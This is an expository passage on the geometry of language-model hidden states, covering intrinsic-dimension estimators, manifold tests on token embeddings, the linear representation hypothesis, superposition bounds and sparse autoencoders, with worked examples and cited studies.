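*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured the linear and intrinsic dimensions of the states in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The linear dimension grew in proportion to the model's width and was in the thousands in the larger models. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 regardless of width.

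The linear dimension also depends heavily on how one defines it. A common alternative to the 99% cutoff, which *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) also uses, is the participation ratio

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th axis. Suppose one axis has 98% of the variance, as massive activations can cause, and the other 4,095 axes share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then 1.04, but reaching 99% of the variance takes 2,049 axes. Model families differ too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the axes needed for 50, 70 and 90% of the variance, and found that GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models show the opposite trend in their middle layers to BERT, Gemma and Llama.

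### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension use the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) showed that the two nearest are enough.

Draw a ball around a point so that its surface just touches the second nearest neighbour, at distance $r_2$. Only one other point lies inside the ball, the nearest neighbour, at distance $r_1$. If the density of points is constant throughout the ball, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The probability that it lies within the smaller radius $r_2/x$ is then the ratio of the two volumes, which in $d$ dimensions is $x^{-d}$. So

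$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

and the density itself has dropped out. In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In 20 dimensions the median ratio is only 1.035, and in 4,096 dimensions it is 1.00017.

The logarithm of the ratio has an average of $1/d$, which gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

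for $n$ points. Take five states with these made-up distances:

| State | Nearest neighbour | Second neighbour | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 1.02 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 1.08 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 46.8 | 1.04 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 1.10 | 0.095 |

The logarithms add up to 0.280, so the estimate is $5/0.280 \approx 17.9$. The random error for $n$ points is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 45% for five points and 2% for 1,800. Random error is therefore a minor problem in published estimates, and the assumption of constant density is a bigger one.

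Facco and colleagues tested their method on datasets of known dimension, each with 2,500 points. They fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using the formula above. They estimated 14.09 dimensions for a uniform 14-dimensional cube without edges, and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with a few very distant points, the estimate was only 6.05, because those points had huge ratios. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios raised it to 22.16.

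### Estimates across the layers

In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of the states in image classifiers rises through the early layers and then falls. In 2023, Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues reported a peak in the middle layers of large transformers. In 2025, Emily Cheng and colleagues reported a peak in language models and interpreted it as a phase in which the model forms abstract linguistic information.

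*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) later reported similar estimates, mostly between 5 and 38 dimensions, for models with widths of 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used five sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each 100 words long, and found the middle peak in every model and a second peak near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models.

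Mabrok estimated the dimension in six models from about 1,800 vectors per layer, taken at every position in a sample of Wikipedia passages. The table gives the highest estimate from any layer after the embeddings. The second method, by Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel, uses the same principle but averages over more neighbours.

| Model | Width | Peak, two neighbours | Share of width | Peak, more neighbours | Last layer, more neighbours |
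|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The estimated dimension is a smaller share of the width in larger models because the width grows while the estimate hardly changes. Estimates that use more neighbours are 20 to 39% higher than those that use two. Mabrok treats this as a known upward bias of the Levina–Bickel method in small samples, although other researchers say the method is biased downward in high dimensions.

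Lee and colleagues used an artificial grammar to investigate what the low intrinsic dimension reflects. Its longest sentences had 12 slots with 50 possible words each. The researchers either chose each word independently or chose two, three or four neighbouring words together, which left 12, 6, 4 or 3 independent choices. By the end of training, the intrinsic dimension tracked the number of independent choices in meaningful sentences. The linear dimension tracked the variety of word combinations, even when the words were in random order. This supports a link between intrinsic dimension and the structure of the input, but the estimate isn't a count of choices, because each slot is filled from a list of separate words rather than by a value that varies continuously.

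### Why the estimate depends on scale

A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from a distance and three-dimensional under a microscope. Facco and colleagues reproduced this effect with 50,000 points on a flat plane, adding a little noise in 20 other directions. With a sample of about 1,000 points, the estimated dimension was 2. With larger samples, the nearest neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. Adding data therefore changed the scale of the measurement as well as its accuracy.

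*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gride, a method that lets researchers choose the scale without discarding data. It uses more distant neighbours, typically the ones ranked $k/2$ and $k$. With a larger $k$, it measures the dimension over a wider area around each point.

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, used Gride to show how much the choice of texts affects the estimated dimension. They compared states at nouns with states at prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 of each and $k = 128$. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but this may not mean that their meanings are richer, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind,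 with 400 contexts per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

The reversal occurs because states at the same word form clusters. To study it, Osman and colleagues built sets of 10,000 states from between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. Take 250 nouns with 40 contexts each:

- At $k = 16$, the 8th and 16th neighbours can both be other occurrences of the same noun, so the estimate describes how that noun's state varies with context.
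- At $k = 64$, the 32nd neighbour can still be the same noun but the 64th can't, since only 39 other occurrences exist. The estimate mixes two kinds of distance.
- At $k = 128$, the 64th and 128th neighbours must both be different nouns, so the estimate describes how nouns are arranged relative to each other.

With $N$ states and $n$ different words, the change begins at $n = N/k$. Osman and colleagues found the change at this point in eight models from five families, without fitting any constant. As the number of nouns in a set increased, the estimates fell up to this point and rose after it.

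This also explains the original comparison between nouns and prepositions. The 2,600 nouns had only about four contexts each on average, while each preposition had more than 200. At $k = 128$, the noun estimate therefore mostly reflected how different words were arranged, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected variation within single words.

Samples of ordinary text contain both cases. Among 10,000 passages cut off at an arbitrary word, several hundred may end in "the", while many other final words occur once. A single average therefore mixes distances between occurrences of the same common word with distances between different rare words. The middle peak does not depend on this mixing, since Osman and colleagues found it on both sides of the change. They also found a second, sharper peak in the late layers, but only near the change, and they consider it an artefact. In early and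 middle layers, nearly all the closest neighbours of a state were other occurrences of the same word. By the last layers this share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, so the estimate increasingly reflects distances between different words. The late peaks in the Wikipedia samples of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen could have the same cause.

### How many dimensions a sample can reveal

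The number of points limits how small a scale anyone can examine. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle worked out in 1992 what this means for methods that count the pairs of points within a radius $r$. If a $d$-dimensional set extends over a distance $D$, the share of pairs closer than $r$ is roughly $(r/D)^d$. A sample of $n$ points has about $n^2/2$ pairs, and at least some of them must be that close for the method to work. Ignoring the factor of two, this requires

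$$d \le \frac{2\log n}{\log (D/r)}$$

If "local" means within a tenth of the width of the set, 1,800 points can reveal at most 6.5 dimensions and 10,000 points at most 8. Detecting 20 dimensions would require ten billion points.

Mabrok's estimates of about 20 are well above the limit for 1,800 points, but they could still be right, because the two-neighbour method uses whatever distances the sample contains. Facco and colleagues recovered 14 dimensions from 2,500 points, for which the limit is 6.8, but their points came from a cube with constant density. In a 20-dimensional set of 1,800 points, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 70% as far away as the set's whole extent, so the estimate is reliable only if the density is roughly constant over almost the entire set. The clusters that Osman and colleagues found make this unlikely for states.

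Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested the two-neighbour and Levina–Bickel methods on simulated data and found that the estimates fall drastically further below the true dimension as it increases. A low estimate therefore doesn't rule out a much higher true dimension.

### What a rising estimate measures

Researchers often reply that estimates of dimension can still be used to compare layers even if they are too low. Schulte and Rügamer dispute this with a theorem about Lipschitz functions, which stretch no distance by more than some fixed factor. Such a function can't raise the dimension of a set, for example by spreading a line out into a sheet. Most neural networks have Lipschitz layers, so in these networks the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates do rise, in both image networks and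 language models, which is why Schulte and Rügamer doubt that they can be used to compare layers.

The theorem fits image networks better than language models because it requires each layer's vectors to be a function of the previous layer's vectors. In a language model, the state at the last token also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. For example, all prefixes of the same length that end in "the" have the same last-token state before the first layer, so those states form a single point, which has dimension zero. After the first layer the states differ, so their dimension can rise. The dimension of the combined vectors at all positions still can't rise.

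Schulte and Rügamer make a second argument that does apply to language models. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many prefixes up to any given length, and therefore finitely many states. A finite set of points has dimension zero, so any positive estimate, such as 20, is strictly speaking wrong. In practice, researchers mean the dimension of a continuous set from which the states look like a sample, and whether such a set exists is a separate question. Similarly, a printed photograph looks continuous at reading distance, but a magnifying glass shows that it is made of separate ink dots.

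Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what does produce the middle peak. In the early layers, the distances to near and farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours move from distances of 10 and 11 to 30 and 31, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.03, and a dimension estimate based on such ratios rises from 10.5 to 30.5.

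They ruled out two simple explanations. The width stays at 4,096 throughout, and the average cosine between states hardly changes with depth. What did follow the same curve was the entropy of the variance,

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th axis. It is high when the variance is spread over many axes. They conclude that the peak reflects how evenly the states spread over linear directions. The match is close, but it concerns the shape of the curve within a model. It doesn't explain why wider models have more linear dimensions and about the same intrinsic estimate.

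### Manifolds and the test on token vectors

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension around each of its points. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. A figure of eight isn't a manifold, because four arms meet at the crossing. A sheet with a thread attached isn't one either, because its dimension changes from 2 to 1. The sheet and thread form a stratified space, which is a set made of manifolds of different dimensions joined together. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.

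Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this for the embedding vectors of the input tokens. For one token at a time, they count how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$ and let $r$ grow. On a $d$-dimensional manifold with evenly spread tokens, the count grows like $r^d$, so

$$\log(\text{count}) \approx d \log r + \text{constant}$$

and a plot of the two logarithms is a straight line with slope $d$. A change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

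Whether the slope rises or falls also matters. In a long, narrow strip, the slope falls from 2 to 1 once the circle is wider than the strip. Robinson and colleagues allow for this with a more general model, the fibre bundle, which has the same small-scale structure attached at every point of a larger shape. The slope in a fibre bundle can only fall as the radius grows, so if it rises, as it does for a point on the thread once the circle reaches the sheet, they reject this model too.

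| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Median slope, small radius | Median slope, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

One of the 40 tokens in Mistral-7B is "poured", from the example about tea. Others where the fibre bundle fails have several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "monitor" in Mistral-7B and "affect" in GPT-2. Many are word fragments. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have the same tokens, but different tokens are irregular in each model, so training must affect where the irregularities lie.

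The 195 rejections cover only about 0.12% of the 164,543 tokens. Robinson and colleagues reject at a p-value below 0.001 and state that their p-values account for multiple testing. The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on that correction. Uncorrected tests on the same number of perfectly regular tokens would produce about 165 rejections by chance. The most extreme token in each model is more reliable evidence, and one irregular point is enough to show that a set isn't a manifold. That token's p-value stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens in the model, which is a strict correction.

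A sharply curved manifold can also produce a change of slope. The test therefore assumes a limit on curvature, expressed as the reach, which is the largest distance within which every point has a unique closest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, and tighter bends lower it. Robinson and colleagues chose the limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, some rejections may indicate sharp bends rather than real breaks. Passing the test does not show whether the states around a token form a manifold.

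They also argue that the dimension varies too much between tokens for them to form a manifold. In GPT-2, the middle half of the dimension estimates from small-radius slopes runs from 20 to 531. But in Llemma-7B, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile are all exactly 4,096, the width of the model, which looks more like an upper limit of the calculation than a measured dimension.

An earlier study, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), used different ranges of radius and reached a similar conclusion. It found a median dimension of 15.8 for GPT-2's tokens that contain a digit and 498 for the rest, and described the token vectors as a stratified space. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have only 44 and 31 tokens with digits, and nearly half of these had no close neighbours.

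### Whether context removes the irregular points

Robinson, Dey and Chiang argue that the irregularities don't permanently disappear when a model processes token vectors together in a context. Let $T$ be the set from which the token vectors come, and $T^w$ the set of all lists of $w$ such vectors. By their lemma, if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are manifolds, then $Y$ must be one too. Suppose $T$ is not a manifold but $T^{w-1}$ is. Then $T^w = T^{w-1} \times T$ can't be a manifold, because if it were, $T$ would be one too. So if the irregularities disappear at some length, they return when the prompt gets one token longer.

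The lemma is false for manifolds in general. R. H. Bing showed in 1959 that the product of a line and a certain space that isn't a manifold is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma does hold for smooth surfaces, which is the case that matters for Mabrok's claim. A more important limitation is that $T^w$ contains lists of separate input vectors, while the state at the last token is a single vector that the model computes from such a list. A computation can remove an irregularity, for example by pressing the thread flat against the sheet.

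A second theorem shows that typical transformers preserve the structure of $T^w$ in their output if one collects enough output tokens, but no more than the context length $w$. The number of tokens must exceed $2wd/\ell$, where $d$ is the dimension of a manifold that contains $T$, and $\ell$ is the width. For Mistral-7B, with $w = \ell = 4{,}096$ and $d = 48$, this means 97 tokens, which is well within the limit. Llemma-7B would need 8,193, more than its context allows, unless one uses the lower dimension from the larger radius. The theorem concerns a series of outputs, so it doesn't show that the states at any one layer are irregular. A particular trained model also need not be "typical" in the theorem's technical sense. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to give less stable answers, but leave the experiment to future work.

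### The claim of a smooth surface in later layers

Mabrok accepts the result about token vectors and proposes that the transformer creates a manifold from the first layer onwards. Under this hypothesis, all the states at a layer lie on the latent semantic manifold, a smooth, connected surface of finite extent whose dimension is far below the width.

As stated, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. There are finitely many states up to any given prompt length, and in three or more dimensions a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. That curve is a one-dimensional manifold containing all the states, although it would twist sharply. The hypothesis rules something out only if it also limits the manifold's curvature, as the reach does in the test on token vectors.

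Mabrok offers several kinds of evidence, but most of them would look much the same without a manifold:

- **The estimates of about 20 dimensions.** The estimator starts from the assumption that the points lie evenly on a manifold and returns a number for any set of points, including a stratified one.
- **Low curvature.** Mabrok finds the main axes of each small neighbourhood and measures how much of the variance lies outside them, which is only about 0.00001. But in models such as GPT-2 a few coordinates can account for nearly all the distance between states. The main axes then capture almost everything, even if the other coordinates are scattered irregularly.
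- **The share of close calls.** The theory predicts that the share of states whose two highest logits differ by less than $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and in all six models it roughly does. Any smooth distribution of logit differences with some weight near zero has this property, so a cloud that filled every dimension could show it too.
- **Two-dimensional pictures.** Mabrok's UMAP plots show clear clusters. UMAP produces a layout whether or not the data come from a manifold.

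The experiments assume a smooth manifold and describe it without testing whether it exists. Mabrok acknowledges that this hypothesis could fail, for example if the state jumps suddenly when context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. Mabrok also suggests checking whether the estimated dimension changes significantly with the size of the neighbourhood, which would mean the states don't lie on a single well-defined manifold. The published experiments don't include this check. Osman and colleagues did vary the neighbourhood, in other models, and found that the estimate can change greatly depending on whether the neighbours are occurrences of the same word.

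The slope test would be more direct, because it needs only the distances between points and works on states as well as token vectors. However, clusters of states for the same word could affect its result. In a set with 40 contexts for each noun, the number of states within a given radius of one state might rise to 40, level off in the gap between clusters, and climb again as the radius reaches other nouns. That increase in slope would be evidence against both a manifold and a fibre bundle. It would be most likely in the early and middle layers, where the clusters are tightest.

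## Describing states by directions

One can describe each state at a layer separately, as a sum of vectors that stand for properties of the text, whether or not the states form a smooth surface. The state at the end of *She poured the tea into the* might be the sum of a vector for drinks, one for the past tense, one for "a noun comes next" and many more. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that states work this way. An invertible linear change of coordinates can alter distances and angles, but it preserves this kind of description because the transformed state is the sum of the transformed vectors.

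### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that a feature's value can be estimated from a state with an inner product. Suppose $z_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for the prefix $x$, for example 1 if the prefix is about tea and 0 if it isn't. Then some vector $b_i$ gives $\langle b_i, h(x)\rangle \approx z_i(x)$, possibly after adding a constant. To find $b_i$, researchers collect states, label the prefixes and fit a linear probe, which is a linear regression or a linear classifier.

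The second claim is that adding a vector to a state, called a steering vector, changes the feature. The steering vector is often the average state over texts with the feature minus the average over texts without it. If the claim holds, adding the steering vector for tea makes the model continue as though the text were about tea.

The third claim is that features combine by addition:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

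where $a_i$ is the representation vector of feature $i$ and $m$ is the number of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation and the first claim linear accessibility. Researchers often treat the two as equivalent, but a state with a single coordinate is enough to separate them. Let two features each be 0 or 1, and let

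$$h = z_1 + 2 z_2$$

The features combine by addition, and the state is then 0, 1, 2 or 3. As in binary notation, each value corresponds to exactly one combination of features, so no information is lost. A linear probe can detect the second feature by checking whether $h$ exceeds 1.5. It can't detect the first, which is present at 1 and 3 but absent at 0 and 2, because no single threshold separates those pairs.

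A probe can also read a property from a state even when changing that property in the state doesn't affect the model's output. For example, a probe might find the type of bracket in the state at "private" while the model gets it from the cache.

Even when all three claims hold, reading a feature and changing it may require different vectors. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose representation vectors aren't perpendicular. If $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the probe vectors $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -0.75)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1.25)$ read both features perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. A text about a happy cat has the state $(1.6, 0.8)$, and both probes return 1. Adding $a_{\text{cat}}$ to a state raises the cat reading by 1 and doesn't change the happy reading.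 Adding the probe vector $b_{\text{cat}}$ instead raises the cat reading by 1.56 and lowers the happy reading by 0.94.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A language model presumably needs far more features than its few thousand dimensions, and superposition is the proposal that it stores them along directions that are not all perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest instructive case, three features in a plane.

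Suppose the features "about tea", "in French" and "contains a date" have vectors of length 1 that point 120° apart. The inner product of any two is then $-\tfrac12$. We can read a feature by taking the inner product of the state with the feature's vector and then applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features present | Inner products (tea, French, date) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
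| Tea | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tea and French | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Interference is the unwanted contribution of one feature to the reading of another. When only one of the three features is present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the reading is exact. When two are present, each appears at half its proper strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and the state is the same as for a text with none of the features, so no method of reading the state could tell the two texts apart.

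Sparsity makes this tolerable, because errors occur only when features coincide. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only 0.03%. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third produces an average squared error about 65 times that of the triangle. Sharing no longer gives a lower error once each feature occurs in more than a third of texts. Shi and colleagues report that small networks trained to compress sparse features adopt such arrangements, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

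They also show that a standard way of scoring probes can mislead. If two features lie at opposite ends of a single axis, so that $h = z_1 - z_2$, a linear regression on $h$ explains only half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are. With ReLU, the explained share is $1 - p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often each feature occurs, or about 99% when $p = 0.01$. A linear classifier that checks whether $h$ exceeds 0.5 would do just as well as ReLU here. A low regression score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is missing from a state.

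### How many features fit

In thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so each pair of features interferes only a little. The question is how much the interference adds up when $k$ features are present at once. If every overlap between two vectors is below $\varepsilon/k$, the total error in any reading stays below $\varepsilon$. Garg and colleagues use vectors whose coordinates are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ with random signs. For $m$ such vectors, the probability that some pair overlaps too much is below

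$$m^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{2k^2}\right)$$

Once this is below 1, a suitable set of vectors must exist, and this happens at a width of about $4k^2 \ln m / \varepsilon^2$. The required width grows with the logarithm of $m$, the number of features, so $m$ can grow exponentially with the width. The required width grows much faster with $k$, the number of features present at once, because $k$ is squared.

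Their main result is that no cleverer arrangement avoids most of this cost. Any set of representation and probe vectors that works for every combination of $k$ features needs a width of at least the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

The proof shows that in a narrower space, some probe must overlap noticeably with the representation vectors of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so they add up in a text with exactly those $k$ features, and the probe gives a wrong reading. Adding a constant and applying an increasing function such as ReLU after the inner product doesn't fix this for features that are either present or absent. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that explains a state needs only on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, a result from compressed sensing in the 2000s.

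Real texts rarely contain the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, therefore asks what width is enough for one given set of features, with high probability over random directions. Random overlaps are typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size and vary in sign, so they partly cancel. Together, $k$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$, compared with $k/\sqrt d$ in the worst case. Without noise, a width of $2k \ln(2m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ keeps every reading accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. The table applies both formulas to a million features, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

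| Features present at once | Sufficient width, every combination | Sufficient width, a given combination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,500 | 610 |
| 20 | 88,000 | 3,100 |
| 100 | 2,200,000 | 15,300 |

The middle figure in the last row is more than the number of features, so meeting the guarantee would take more dimensions than giving each feature its own. In a model of width 4,096, about 26 features could be read at once under Vompa's conditions, but only four under the stricter ones. If an ordinary state contains dozens of features, models must work because the combinations that would cause misreadings are rare.

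Both calculations treat features as arbitrary labels with well-chosen or random vectors. In a real model, training determines the vectors, and features occur together in patterns. Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer with a few thousand neurons can apply only a few thousand probes to the state. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit have shown that a layer of width $d$ can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ functions from certain families of simple logical functions, far fewer than the exponential number of features it can store.

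### Training a sparse autoencoder

In a trained model, nobody knows the features or their vectors in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them from the states alone. It is a small network with two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(E(h - c) + e\bigr), \qquad \hat h = D z + c$$

The encoder matrix $E$ turns the state into a list $z$ of perhaps 16,000 numbers, or millions in the largest versions, most of which should be zero. Each entry is called a latent. The decoder matrix $D$ has one column of length 1 for each latent, and the sum of these columns, weighted by $z$, should reproduce the state. The vectors $c$ and $e$ are learned constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

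$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over a large number of states. A single autoencoder for the small model Gemma-2-2B takes states from 500 million tokens, Shi and colleagues report. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes every active latent costly, and a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser lists and worse reconstructions.

The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain nonzero. If a state is 5 times one decoder column and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 4.5$. One common variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents.

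After training an autoencoder, researchers look at the texts on which a latent is most active and describe what they have in common. They also test whether another language model can predict from that description where the latent will be active. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that a normally trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on this test, while one whose directions stayed at their random starting values scored 0.87. Being able to describe a latent is therefore little evidence that training found the model's own directions.

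The encoder's vector for a latent often differs from the decoder's, which has caused some confusion about which matrix contains the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues resolve this by giving each feature both a probe vector and a representation vector, as in the cat example. Vompa points to a more serious limitation. The encoder makes a single linear pass before its ReLU, so it can find only features that linear probes can read. A transformer could in principle use its several layers to recover more tightly packed features step by step, and an ordinary autoencoder would miss those. It is unknown whether real models store features that densely.

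### Lists that change with the settings

Different sparse autoencoders for the same layer often learn different latents, though they should agree if they found the model's true features. When researchers increase the number of latents, one latent tends to split into several narrower ones. For example, separate latents for commas, full stops and brackets might replace a single latent for punctuation. Researchers choose the number of latents, and nothing in the method identifies one level of detail as the model's own.

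Patrick Leask and colleagues tested in 2025 whether splitting ends at indivisible units by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of a first. Many of the columns were sums of a few more general directions, which often resembled latents from a smaller autoencoder. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Shi and colleagues take this as a reason not to treat individual latents as the standard units of a model. One weakness of the test is that the second autoencoder is also trained to favor short sums, whatever vectors it is given. But latents also differ between autoencoders of the same size. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starts, and for one layer of Llama 3 8B only about 30% of the latents matched.

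### What the reconstruction leaves out

The sums also fail to reproduce the states completely. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that a sparse autoencoder with $n$ latents leaves unexplained as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. Even an infinite list would leave nearly 19%, though that figure extrapolates far beyond the measured sizes.

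The missing part can be partly predicted from the state, so it isn't purely random noise. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the state to the error vector. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of an average coordinate, depending on the autoencoder. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

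An incomplete list would explain some of this. If an autoencoder lacks a direction, its error along that direction is the state's own component, which is a linear function of the state. Consistent with this, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the list grew. The remaining error stayed roughly constant and was harder to reconstruct with a further autoencoder. It also affects the model's predictions, since replacing the state with its reconstruction raised the loss in proportion to the length of each part. Engels and colleagues suggest that states may contain a dense component that no short sum can express. Curved features could also be responsible, since approximating them more closely takes ever more straight directions, but neither explanation is established.

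### Polytopes, hierarchies and random data

Some researchers have studied how the directions relate to one another. Earlier work by Park, Choe and Veitch covered concepts with an opposite, such as male and female, which correspond to a difference between two vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) extend this work to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal", and give each a vector with a definite length. A category with several members then becomes a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are the members' vectors. For example, the category of mammals, birds, fish and reptiles forms a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron is a simplex, a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions.

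The second claim, about hierarchies, is that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird", because making a text more about animals shouldn't favour birds over fish. Choe and colleagues proved this within their theory, using the causal inner product, and reported that it held for more than 900 concepts from the lexical database WordNet in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. Their measurements used unembedding vectors, so each concept's words had to be single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for the middle layers that can also handle names longer than one token, such as Babe Ruth as an instance of a baseball player.

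Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both patterns are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and they obtained similar results from random data. In the case of the polytopes, any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, whether they stand for kinds of animal or for four randomly chosen words. *Symmetry in Data Mining and Analysis* (2008) describes a stronger result, that nearly every subset of reasonable size among random points in very high dimensions spans a face of the point cloud's outer surface.

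The perpendicular hierarchies have a similar explanation, at least if one uses the simplest possible estimate. Take $N$ word vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Let $\bar w$ be their average and $\bar z$ the average of any $n$ of them. Then

$$\langle \bar w,\, \bar z - \bar w\rangle = \frac{n}{Nn} - \frac{N}{N^2} = 0$$

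A hundred random words and any twenty of them therefore pass the test as well as animals and birds do. Choe and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but the experiments with random data indicate that their estimate has the same problem.

They do not appear to have published a reply. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the objection, suggested trying other measures of similarity, but these would help only if they could distinguish real categories from random ones. Models may still encode hierarchies geometrically, but perpendicular vectors and polytopes can't serve as evidence that they do. There are independent theoretical reasons to expect simplices, since neural collapse produces them in classifiers, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites extensions of that theory to language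 models.

### Angles that match human judgements

A convincing test needs a pattern that random vectors would not show. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares the geometry of Llama models with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. About 24 people rated each word on each scale.

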